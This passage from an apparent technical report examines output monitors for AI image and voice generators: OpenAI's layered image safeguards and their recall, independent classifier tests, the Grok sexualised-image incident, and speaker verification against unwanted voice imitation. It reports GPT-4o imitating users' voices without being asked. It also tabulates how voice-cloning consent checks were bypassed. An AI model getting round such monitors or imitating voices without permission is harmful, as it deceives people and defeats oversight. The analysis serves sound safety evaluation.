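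In the live service, the prompt layer runs first and removes the easier cases before the image layer can check them. In standard mode, the prompt layer would stop 529 of the 685 requests, leaving 156 violating pictures. The image layer would catch 129 of those, or 83%, a little below its 87.3% on the full set. In thinking mode, the image layer would catch 184 of the remaining 242, or 76%. An output monitor's recall in production therefore depends partly on the filter that runs before it.

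The counts also show whether the two layers tend to fail on the same images. If their errors were independent, the share that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

standard mode: (87/685) × (156/685) = 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%

thinking mode: (107/464) × (242/464) = 23.1% × 52.2% = 12.0%

The observed shares were 3.9% and 12.5%. In standard mode that is 27 images, where independence predicts about 20, so the layers probably share some blind spots, though the excess is only just larger than chance would easily explain. In thinking mode the excess is only two images, which chance could easily explain. Overall, the layers fail almost independently, which is plausible because one works from the words of the request and the other from the picture. For the same reason, Anthropic gained more by pairing its probe with a text classifier than by pairing two text classifiers.

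The two layers could be nearly independent across the whole test and still fail together in one policy area. A request for an image of a real politician in an invented scandal might get past both layers if neither recognised the politician, and an average over all areas wouldn't reveal this.

### Lower recall, same result

The share of all images that were unsafe and got through was nearly the same in both modes, at 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in standard mode, although thinking mode looks worse in the table. If we scale the thinking-mode results down to 3,112 images, the generator would make about 208 violative images, compared with 685 in standard mode, and about 26 would get past both layers, compared with 27. So the generator's extra training prevented about 477 violative images in the test, but only about one of them would have reached a user.

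The most likely reason is that thinking mode turns blatant requests, most of which the monitors would have caught anyway, into safe ones, so the remaining violations come from subtler requests. This would explain why the prompt layer's recall dropped from 77.2% to 47.8%, although OpenAI doesn't say whether this was the cause. There were few misses, so thinking mode's true rate of misses could be anywhere from about 40% lower than standard mode's to about 50% higher.

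Recall alone is a poor way to compare two products. A safer generator leaves its monitor with harder cases, which can lower the monitor's recall without making anyone worse off.

The bigger gap in the published results is the false positive rate. In standard mode, 2,427 of the test images were acceptable, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of them the layers would have blocked. Its headline measure, "safe output", counts an image as safe if it is acceptable or if the system catches it, so a monitor that blocked everything would score 100%. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts usage at 4 billion images a week. If nearly all of those are acceptable, each 0.1 percentage point of false positives means about 4 million wrongly blocked images a week.

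### Images 2.5 and the meaning of "blocked"

OpenAI released Images 2.5 with two models, Sunburst and Flare, and a system card dated 8 September 2026. It replaced the text classifiers at the start of the pipeline with checks by a language model, and added a check that analyzes uploaded images and prompts together to catch malicious edits. Like Anthropic's exchange classifier, this check judges material in context. A family photograph is much more alarming when it comes with the prompt "make the clothes see-through".

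OpenAI again used prompts designed to break its rules, and it ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison.

| Outcome of an adversarial prompt | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image generated | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| Blocked, no image shown | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

Sunburst's share of unsafe images is a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but none of the differences in the bottom row is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two systems had different outcomes to check whether one system came out ahead more often than chance would explain. The evidence for progress is that both new models produced significantly more safe images and significantly fewer blocks, which doesn't establish that fewer unsafe images get through.

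The table doesn't contain enough information to compute recall. OpenAI labels the middle row "Unsafe Generation Blocked", but defines it as prompts that its moderation blocked with no image shown, and some of those prompts might have produced acceptable pictures. Out of 1,000 prompts, Sunburst's safeguards blocked about 219 and let through about 11 unsafe images. If all the blocked prompts would have led to violative images, recall was 21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09), or 95%. If 100 of them would have led to harmless pictures, the safeguards stopped 119 of 130 violative images, and recall was 92%.

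The April test of Images 2.0 avoided this problem by generating every picture and then grading it, but the change in method makes it hard to compare results across the two cards. Images 2.0 let through 0.87% in the first test and 1.64% in the second, probably because the prompts and counting differed, not because the product got worse.

OpenAI also gives results for each policy area, but some areas had few prompts, so the results should be read with caution. On extremism, Images 2.0 showed unsafe images for 2.56% of prompts and both 2.5 models showed none. These percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which case the improvement would be a single image. On sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of Sunburst's prompts and let through 0.52%. The weakest area was "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing", where Sunburst showed unsafe images for 2.86% of prompts and Flare for 3.27%,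 both slightly more than the 2.45% for Images 2.0. These differences could also easily be due to chance.

### Diagrams that teach biology

Image monitors also have to catch pictures that are dangerous because of the information in them. An infographic can contain the same harmful instructions as a chatbot's answer, and a monitor built to detect nudity or blood would probably miss it.

Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts asking for images that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins, and had a bioweapons expert assess the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged the images accurate enough that they could help a novice. OpenAI therefore treated the model as if it had high biological capability. It wrote a version of its biological policy for images and had the reasoning monitor apply that policy to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

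To test the monitor, OpenAI assembled 772 images that fell into this risk category. It reports that the monitor's recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its live monitors for biological risk in text, but it gives no figure for either, so readers can't check the claim. This is the card's most direct comparison between an image monitor and a text monitor.

A recall figure would have been informative, because with 772 violative images, a measured recall of 90% would have a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The precision claim is harder to interpret, since precision is always 100% on a set that contains only violative images. The claim is meaningful only if OpenAI also tested harmless images, but it doesn't describe any or say what share of the test set they made up.

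For Images 2.5, OpenAI makes the same claim about a new set of images, whose size it doesn't give. It also added a test of the generator itself. OpenAI took biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models, had the generator draw a picture showing its working and a final answer, and graded the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the company's threshold for high capability in either subject, but OpenAI kept the biological monitor as a precaution.

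### Google's adjustable filters

Google gives developers more control over what is blocked. Its documentation for Imagen, an image model it has offered through its cloud service, describes filters on both the prompt and the finished picture. Developers could set the blocking threshold, choosing whether to block pictures with even a low probability of harm or only those with a high one. A separate setting let them forbid pictures of people, allow only adults, or, with Google's approval in some cases, allow children too. When the filters blocked some of the pictures in a batch, the developer received only the rest.

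Adjustable thresholds suit a cloud service because a medical publisher and the maker of a children's game would consider different mistakes serious. The documentation explains the settings but doesn't give the recall or false positive rate for any of them, so developers would have to measure these themselves. OpenAI's cards, by contrast, give recall for one fixed configuration of Images 2.0 but much less information about where the thresholds lie.

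Google also offers other organisations its Content Safety API for detecting child abuse images, which OpenAI includes in its guide for developers. The tool scores images and videos and gives higher priority for human review to those more likely to contain abuse. A service using it as an output monitor would still have to choose a score at which to block.

### Grok in January 2026

The most serious public failure of image safeguards so far involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In late December 2025, xAI launched a feature that let users edit images with one click, and many used it to undress people in photographs.

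AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), from a European research group, describes a sample of 20,000 images that Grok's account on X generated between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. A separate analysis, reported in Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 11,000 an hour. Of these images, around 23,000 appeared to show children. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, dates the images to between 29 December and 9 January.

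xAI responded in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures and made them easier to identify, but a subscriber could presumably still make the same ones. On 14 January the company announced "technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* reports that these applied to subscribers too, and that xAI also planned to block some image generation by location, depending on local law.

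xAI's quoted statement doesn't reveal whether the new measures were prompt filters, output monitors or changes to the generator. An output monitor that received only the finished picture would have struggled with many of these cases. A photograph of an adult in a bikini is ordinary, and the violation lies in having made it from a picture of a real person who was dressed and didn't agree to it. The service has the evidence it needs at the moment of the edit, because it holds both the original photograph and the user's instruction.

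A monitor also enforces only the policy that its operator chooses. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the January changes as an attempt to rein in Grok's "Spicy Mode", a setting xAI had built for racier content. A monitor with better recall would not have blocked pictures that xAI's rules allowed.

The restrictions on X seem to have had some effect. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. The second sample overlaps with the announcement on the 14th, so part of the fall may come from the subscriber limit or from safeguards that xAI had quietly introduced beforehand. Minimal attire is only a rough measure of abuse, because it includes people who agreed to the picture and people who don't exist. Users of Grok's own website or app could still generate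 far more explicit images than they could on X.

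## How accurate are image classifiers in independent tests?

OpenAI measured its image monitors with its own prompts and automated grader. Outside researchers can't easily test those monitors separately from the products that contain them, but they can test the image classifiers that companies sell or give away and compare the results with human judgement.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026), from the Greek research centre CERTH, reports the most detailed recent test. The researchers collected 1,500 pictures from five open image generators. A sixth were generated from ordinary news captions and the rest from prompts meant to produce five kinds of harm. Eight people rated the pictures for each kind of harm on a scale from "no" to "extreme", with at least four people rating each picture. The researchers counted a picture as harmful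 if its average rating was mild or worse. They then ran three classifiers with a threshold of 0.5: Google's open ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation service for developers, and Amazon's commercial Rekognition. Each cell of the table gives precision, recall and AUC, in that order.

| Kind of harm | ShieldGemma | OpenAI | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.0%, 20.1%, 0.50 | 98.2%, 30.4%, 0.92 | 64.7%, 70.7%, 0.83 |
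| Violence and gore | 59.3%, 37.2%, 0.79 | 93.4%, 68.6%, 0.94 | 93.7%, 63.4%, 0.81 |
| Self-harm | 9.4%, 58.5%, 0.68 | 93.3%, 14.9%, 0.95 | 17.5%, 64.9%, 0.71 |
| Hate speech | 22.4%, 56.0%, 0.64 | 3.5%, 4.3%, 0.49 | 100%, 6.8%, 0.53 |
| Stereotypes | 9.9%, 31.7%, 0.46 | 5.2%, 8.2%, 0.47 | 0%, 0%, 0.49 |

Recall was low, as the paper says. No classifier caught more than 71% of any kind of harm, and ShieldGemma caught only 37.2% of the violent pictures. The paper also describes precision as high, but that varied much more by classifier and kind of harm. OpenAI's service had high precision for sexual content, violence and self-harm, and Rekognition had it for violence and hate speech. ShieldGemma did not have high precision for any kind of harm.

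### Misses that a threshold could fix

On self-harm, OpenAI's service had the best AUC in the table but a recall of only 14.9%. The percentages imply that about 94 of the 1,500 pictures showed self-harm, and that the service flagged 15 pictures, 14 of them correctly, and missed the other 80 self-harm pictures. As with the text-safety service that Tuzhykov tested, the service ranked the pictures well but its threshold was badly placed, since most self-harm pictures scored below 0.5.

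Lowering the threshold would reduce precision more for some kinds of harm than for others. The study also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. For OpenAI's service it is 0.91 for violence, 0.77 for sexual content and 0.66 for self-harm, so raising recall would reduce precision most for self-harm.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues write that the limitations persist at every threshold. This is true of stereotypes, where all three AUCs are slightly below chance, but not of OpenAI's service on the three kinds of harm it ranks well.

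ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service have no category for stereotypes or hate speech, which partly explains the failure on both. The researchers used the highest score in any available category instead. The human raters also found these cases harder to agree on. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 or more for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but 0.61 for hate speech and 0.62 for stereotypes. All eight raters were of Greek cultural background, and another group might have judged the cases differently.

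ShieldGemma's chance-level AUC on sexual content might reflect a weak model or a problem in how the researchers ran it. The paper doesn't investigate the cause.

The results also depend on how severe a picture must be to count as harmful. Treating mild pictures as acceptable raised OpenAI's recall to 44.4% for sexual content and 78.3% for violence, but only to 19.7% for self-harm. Many of the sexual and violent pictures it had missed were therefore mild.

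### High agreement can hide low recall

OpenAI's moderation service did much better in Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. The paper tested three classifiers on a random sample of 400 images to choose one for labelling a large collection of generated images. Two people labelled each image in the sample as safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. OpenAI's service agreed with their labels on 89.2% of the images, compared with 73.5% for a classifier from an earlier study, *Unsafe Diffusion*, and 59.0% for the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion.

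With 400 images, the margins of error are three to five percentage points, so the ranking is reliable. But agreement counts correct passes as well as correct catches, so it can be high even when a monitor misses nearly everything it should flag. In the CERTH test, OpenAI's service agreed with the human raters about self-harm on 94.6% of 1,500 pictures, but a program that never flagged anything would have agreed on 93.7%.

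Leng and colleagues don't report how many of the 400 images were unsafe, so readers can't calculate recall. The sample may also have included many images that were obviously safe. In a separate check on 50 crude prompts, two of the seven generators produced garbled pictures most of the time, and OpenAI's service passed almost all of them.

The Stable Diffusion checker scored low partly because it screens only for sexual content, while the human labels also covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political images.

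### Photographs and generated images

Many image classifiers were trained on photographs, and generated images may differ from photographs in style, texture and layout. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between training data and later inputs, called distribution shift, is a likely cause of the poor recall they found. They tested no photographs, so they can't confirm this from their data.

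*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared classifiers on web and generated images, though the classifiers it tested are now old. Its dataset has about 10,000 hand-labelled images, half from the web and half from a gallery of generated art. On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion checker had an F1 score of 0.833 for web images and 0.727 for generated ones. Two classifiers trained on web images, NSFW Detector and NudeNet, also did worse on generated images. The classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*, which was trained on generated images, did better on them, scoring 0.815 compared with 0.692 on web images. This reversal is consistent with classifiers doing worse on images unlike their training data, and is hard to explain if generated images are just harder to classify.

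The two halves still differed in subject as well as origin. To hold the subject fixed, the researchers took 17 photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly and made 153 variations, either repainting them in the style of an oil painting or cutting them into grids. Accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. Differences in policy still make this result hard to interpret. The researchers counted a painted nude as unsafe if the original photograph was, but acknowledged that this is an open question. A classifier that marks the painting safe might be failing to recognise nudity, or it might have learned from labels that permit nudity in art.

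*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how training data affects image generators, includes a much larger comparison. To sort its training data, the study ran four classifiers on 7.94 million synthetic images and 1.5 million photographs. The table shows the share that each classifier flagged. The synthetic figure in the last row is calculated from the paper's counts so that both columns show shares of all images.

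| Classifier | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 2.43% | 1.18% |
| ShieldGemma | 1.72% | 1.07% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.76% | 3.38% |
| At least one of the four | 15.7% | 6.1% |

The four classifiers disagreed on nearly every image in the last row, because at most 1.21% of the synthetic images and 0.94% of the photographs can have been flagged by all four. They therefore disagreed on synthetic images about two and a half times as often as on photographs.

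Most of that gap comes from one classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 3. The other three together could have flagged at most 5.4% of the synthetic images and 3.2% of the photographs. The photographs may also have been easier to classify. The collection they came from included scores for sexual content, and no image scored above 0.5, which suggests that someone had already removed the borderline cases.

Another result in the same paper is evidence against the explanation that Llama Guard 3 simply has a stricter policy. Friedrich and colleagues ran the four classifiers on pictures that one of their own models had made, mostly from adversarial prompts. ShieldGemma flagged 19.3% of them, while Llama Guard 3 and the Stable Diffusion checker tied for the lowest rate, 9.2%. Llama Guard 3 therefore flagged far more than the others on one synthetic set but no more than any of them on another. It may have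 a rule about a subject that was common in the training images and that the others ignore, or it may raise false alarms on a particular style. Nobody labelled the images by hand, so the data show that the classifiers disagreed but not which was wrong. Having people label a few hundred of the images that only Llama Guard 3 flagged would probably settle the question.

The evidence so far suggests that distribution shift affects older classifiers trained on photographs. Differing policies are at least as good an explanation as distribution shift for the disagreement in *No Safe Dose*.

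### Giving the model the policy

If policies differ this much, a classifier with fixed categories will suit few services. Some newer open models instead take the policy as part of their input. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that receives an image together with written definitions of the forbidden categories. To add a category, an operator writes a definition and describes a few examples in words. A language model then turns the definition into a structured rule. The operator doesn't have to collect new harmful images or retrain the model. The model can return a label alone or a label with an explanation.

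A model trained heavily on one list of categories tends to keep using that list regardless of the prompt. To prevent this, the developers trained SafeVision on six question-and-answer pairs for each image, some about the picture's content and some about the policy. They tested it on eight categories outside its training set, including gambling and cults. It did about as well as general models such as GPT-4o and much better than LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3. It performed best with four written examples and worse with more. A version with 2 billion parameters kept using the categories it was trained on.

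These are the developers' own tests, and the choice of test set matters a great deal:

| Test set | SafeVision accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T (built by the developers) | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| VisionHarm-C (built by the developers) | 91.3% | 75.8% |
| UnsafeBench | 71.4% | 70.3% |

SafeVision's lead almost disappears on the outside set. The way VisionHarm-T was built also favours SafeVision. The developers kept a harmful image only if four vision models agreed on its category, which removes many hard cases, and they built SafeVision from one of those four models. In UnsafeBench, agreement between the human labellers was only 0.47 (kappa), so some of the apparent errors are probably due to disputable labels.

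SafeVision has a clearer advantage in speed. It took 0.065 seconds to label an image, or 0.313 seconds with an explanation, compared with about 5 seconds for GPT-4o.

General multimodal models have improved since then. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro judged the safety of generated images correctly 93.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and GPT-5.2 87.1%. The human participants scored between 89.1% and 90.1%. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have used only about 300 images, so most of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 was weak on political content, where it was right 42.1% of the time, compared with 78.9% for each of the other two models.

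Specialised open models do worst on images that are harmful because of what someone could do with them, such as forged records or illustrated instructions. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on 500 generated images of this kind, all of which people had confirmed were harmful, and on 200 harmless images in the same formats.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
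|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images equally often, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. GPT-5.4 caught far more harmful images when instructed to check a series of narrower conditions (last row), such as whether the image contains the relevant content and whether its layout supports the harmful use. However, Zhu and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark, so the 90.8% result needs independent confirmation. With only 200 harmless images, a measured false positive rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

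### A classifier is only one part of a service

None of these tests measures what reaches the users of a product like ChatGPT. The CERTH researchers switched off the generators' external safety filters and ran each classifier alone. A real service would have refused some requests and filtered others, and might combine several monitors, as OpenAI does for Images 2.0. The moderation service for developers is a different system from the reasoning monitor inside ChatGPT, so we can infer little about ChatGPT from the service's 14.9% recall on self-harm.

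Thresholds are another difference. A company can tune them for each category on its own traffic, while the CERTH researchers used 0.5 throughout.

Most of the classifiers also received only the image, without the prompt used to generate it. The two rows for Llama Guard 4 show that adding the prompt nearly tripled its recall, with no false alarms on the harmless images.

The prompt can mislead a monitor too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* found that multimodal models often give more weight to the intent of the prompt than to what the image depicts. If a generator turns a violent request into a harmless picture, a monitor with that bias may block it. *FVH-Bench* wouldn't reveal this bias, because every harmful prompt in its detector test came with a harmful image.

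## How does a monitor tell whose voice a model is using?

A voice model can say something harmless in a voice it has no permission to use. OpenAI ran into this problem while testing GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can listen and reply in speech. On rare occasions, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. In a recording published with OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's.

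A transcript of that conversation would contain nothing alarming apart from the odd "No!", so a monitor has to analyze the sound itself to catch the imitation. The usual method is speaker verification, deciding whether a voice sample comes from a given speaker.

### Turning a voice into numbers

A verification system starts with a recording of the known speaker, called the enrolment. It scores how similar each new recording is to the enrolment, and if the score passes a threshold, it accepts the voice as the same speaker's. *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) sets this task for a contest in which the speakers switch between languages.

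*Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) describes one of the contest entries, a fairly standard system. It cuts a recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds and measures how much energy each window has in 80 frequency bands. A neural network turns these measurements into features for each moment, pools the features over the whole recording and compresses the result into an embedding of 256 numbers. During training, the network has to tell thousands of people apart. Each person says different words in different recordings, so training favours features that stay constant in a person's voice. The trained network can then produce embeddings for people who were not in its training data.

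The system compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the measure that Stable Diffusion's safety checker used for pictures. Suppose that embeddings had only three numbers and that a preset voice was stored as v = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Three new clips arrive:

| Clip | Embedding u | Length of u | (u · v) / (length of u × length of v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset voice, several seconds | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
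| Someone else's voice | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 12 / 25 = 0.48 |
| Preset voice, half a second | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 11 / 15 = 0.73 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor accepts both clips of the preset voice and rejects the stranger. If the operator raised the threshold to 0.75 to keep out better imitations, the monitor would also reject the half-second clip of the preset voice.

A given cosine similarity is weaker evidence of a match when the voice resembles many others. Hosseini-Kivanani's system therefore also compares each recording with 500 other speakers and adjusts the score based on how similar they are. This reduced the equal error rate (the error rate when false accepts and false rejects are equally common) from 2.97% to 2.70%.

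### Short clips, noise and unfamiliar languages

The standard benchmark is VoxCeleb1, which contains over 100,000 YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities. According to *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026), the equal error rate on its original test fell from 8.8% with an older statistical method to 0.8% with a widely used neural network. Those results are for whole clips. *FineSpeaker* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured performance with less audio, using its own system and a strong existing one, ReDimNet-B4. It also tested both systems on CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection.

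| System and test | Whole clip | 2 seconds | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet-B4, VoxCeleb1 | 0.57% | 1.62% | 4.17% | 11.25% |
| FineSpeaker, VoxCeleb1 | 0.67% | 1.73% | 3.84% | 9.12% |
| ReDimNet-B4, CN-Celeb | 7.53% | 13.77% | 17.58% | 23.14% |
| FineSpeaker, CN-Celeb | 7.64% | 14.19% | 17.64% | 20.98% |

Errors rise on short clips because a recording reflects the sounds being spoken as well as the person speaking. Over several seconds, the vowels and consonants average out, leaving mostly the voice. A half-second clip may contain only one syllable, so two people saying "no" can get more similar embeddings than one person saying "no" and "yes".

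Developers train most systems on longer clips, which is part of the problem. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) found an even steeper rise in one system's error rate, from 2.4% at three seconds to 18.4% at one second. Retraining on short clips accounted for most of the improvement, lowering the one-second error rate to 10.3%. Adding a module that fills in missing voice features from a stored archive lowered it further, to 8.3%.

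A monitor that runs during a conversation can't just wait for more audio, because the user is already hearing the voice. A longer window also delays detection of a change of speaker. If the model switches voices in mid-sentence, a three-second window at first contains mostly the old voice, so averaging over it hides the new one. Similarly, harmless text hid an attack from Google's averaging probe.

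Checking every second of audio would multiply false alarms, as checking every frame of a video does. If errors were independent, a monitor with a false reject rate of 4.17% per second would wrongly interrupt 1 − 0.9583¹⁰ = 35% of ten-second answers, so an operator would need a more lenient threshold or a way to combine evidence over time. Preset voices are probably easier to verify than celebrities' voices on YouTube, because the service generates them itself and they don't vary with the microphone or the speaker's health.

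Background noise and poor microphones alter the measurements in every window, so part of the embedding reflects the recording conditions. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), which describes a contest in detecting fake speech, reports a test of an ordinary speaker verifier on real voices that volunteers had recorded on their own equipment. Many of the recordings had also gone through telephone or internet compression. The verifier's equal error rate was about 5%, compared with about 1% for the same type of network in Yin and colleagues' VoxCeleb1 test. The speakers also differed, so noise and compression may not account for the whole gap. An output monitor mostly avoids this problem because it can take the model's audio before a loudspeaker plays it.

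Language causes errors even in clean recordings, since people change their rhythm and range of sounds when they switch languages. Farhadipour and colleagues' baseline system had an error rate of 3.07% on 40 languages that were in its training data. The rate was only 0.88% when each person spoke one language and the impostors spoke a different one, because the difference in language helped the system tell them apart. It rose to 5.19% when the true speaker had switched languages and the impostor had not. On recordings entirely in 38 languages that were not in the training data, the rate was 11.59%.

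Hosseini-Kivanani tried to remove the influence of language from the embeddings. The method uses people who speak at least two languages to find the 30 directions in which their embeddings change most between languages, then deletes those directions from every embedding. This reduced the error on familiar languages from 2.70% to 2.18%. On recordings entirely in new languages, the error was 12.15%, slightly worse than the organisers' baseline. The correction seems to have removed differences between particular languages more than the effect of language in general.

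### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-4o

Two safeguards kept GPT-4o to its preset voices, which OpenAI had made with voice actors. The company trained the model on answers in the selected voice, and it built a separate classifier that checked the speaker as the model produced audio. If the voice didn't match the preset one, the system blocked the output and ended the conversation.

GPT-4o probably imitated users' voices because it works by continuing audio that contains both sides of the conversation, so it can continue the user's side as well as its own. OpenAI linked some of the incidents to very short, often inaudible messages from users who were coughing or in noisy places such as a car. A nearly empty message may have made it unclear whose turn came next.

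OpenAI reported the classifier's results per conversation:

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The test included samples in other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human voices. OpenAI says the system caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice, but it doesn't define "meaningful", and a definition that left out small deviations would make 100% easier to reach. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of samples, so the true miss rate could be about 3% if there were 100 deviations or 0.3% if there were 1,000.

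The false positive rate is also missing, and nobody can work it out from precision without the base rate in the test. With perfect recall, the formula for precision rearranges to

f = b(1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − b))

where f is the false positive rate and b is the share of test conversations with a wrong voice. If half of the English conversations had a wrong voice, f would be 4.2%, and the monitor would cut off about one acceptable conversation in 24. If a tenth did, f would be 0.46%, or about one in 216.

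Precision on real traffic would be much lower than 0.96 in either case, because the imitations are rare, according to OpenAI. If the model used a wrong voice in one conversation in 1,000, precision would be about 2% with the higher false positive rate and 18% with the lower one, so most of the conversations the monitor ended would have been fine. OpenAI may still have been right to accept these false alarms, because a chatbot that suddenly answers in the user's own voice could destroy trust in the product, which is worse than the annoyance of a dropped call.

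OpenAI admitted that its moderation might disconnect more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English. The table barely shows this, since precision differs by only one percentage point. But the second row covers roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages, and an average over them could hide a few with many false alarms. The TidyVoice results suggest a plausible cause. If the monitor's samples of a preset voice are mostly in English, the same voice speaking Thai matches them less closely, and the monitor may wrongly reject it.

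### What OpenAI reports about GPT-Live

OpenAI has since moved to voice models that can take in and produce speech at the same time. The *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) describes checks on both the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. The system can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call.

The card has little more than one phrase on imitation. Testers tried the models without any system-level safeguards, and OpenAI concluded that the models were "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation. This is encouraging about the generator, because the models behaved acceptably even without a monitor. But the card doesn't give the number of attempts or the failure rate, so an imitation that happened once in 10,000 conversations could easily have gone unnoticed.

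The card also doesn't mention a classifier that matches the output to a preset voice. OpenAI may have kept the GPT-4o monitor, replaced it or decided it was unnecessary. The phrase about cloning and impersonation seems to concern deliberate requests, while the GPT-4o incidents happened by accident, often in noisy surroundings. OpenAI had testers distort the audio in various ways, but it doesn't report whether this ever made GPT-Live change its voice.

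### Services that clone voices on request

ChatGPT has a short list of permitted voices, and any other voice is an error. A voice-cloning service has no such list, because its customers upload recordings of whoever they want to imitate. An audiobook narrator may upload a minute of clear speech to save studio time, and a fraudster may do the same to sound like somebody's grandson. Both get the good likeness they asked for, and a monitor can't tell from the audio whether the person being imitated agreed.

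A service can verify consent before it creates a voice clone. The customer records a statement giving permission, and the service uses speaker verification to compare the voice in the statement with the voice in the uploaded sample. This checks inputs, as a prompt filter does, and requires one comparison per clone.

The alternative is to exclude protected voices, such as those of politicians and celebrities, by comparing each upload or finished clip with a list. A longer list requires more comparisons, which makes a false match more likely. If the false accept rate is 0.1% per comparison and the errors are independent, a list of 1,000 voices would produce a false match for 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of innocent customers. Keeping the total near 1% would require a rate of about 0.001% per comparison, and that stricter threshold would let more imitations of protected people through. A list also wouldn't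 protect people who aren't famous, such as the grandson.

Consumer Reports, in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published the best-known review of these safeguards in March 2025. The US consumer organisation found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The investigators tried to clone one of their colleagues from existing audio, as IT Brew reported in *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). NBC Miami describes what each service required:

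| Service | Safeguard in early 2025 | How someone could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box confirming permission | Tick the box |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | Play an existing recording from a computer |
| Descript | A spoken consent statement | Clone the voice on another service and generate the statement |

NBC Miami calls Descript's safeguard somewhat effective, while IT Brew says it could easily be bypassed, and both descriptions are fair. Someone with only an old recording of the victim can't produce the statement Descript requires. But four other services would make a clone for anyone who ticked a box, and the clone could then read the statement aloud. Asking for a randomly chosen sentence wouldn't help, because a clone can say any sentence.

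The review was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that it relied partly on information from the companies, some of which didn't respond. The review is also more than a year and a half old, so it is weak evidence of what these services require today. ElevenLabs had other measures at the time, though they don't establish consent. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that the company was one of the few to charge for creating a clone, which should leave a payment record, and that it had partnered with Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company.

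### Is the voice real at all?

A cloned consent statement gets past speaker verification because the clone is meant to have nearly the same embedding as the victim's voice. In *SASV 2022*, Jung, Tak and colleagues (2022) included synthetic voices among the impostors and found that a conventional verifier alone had an equal error rate of 23.83%. The best system in their contest, which also had to reject fake speech, had a rate of 0.13%.

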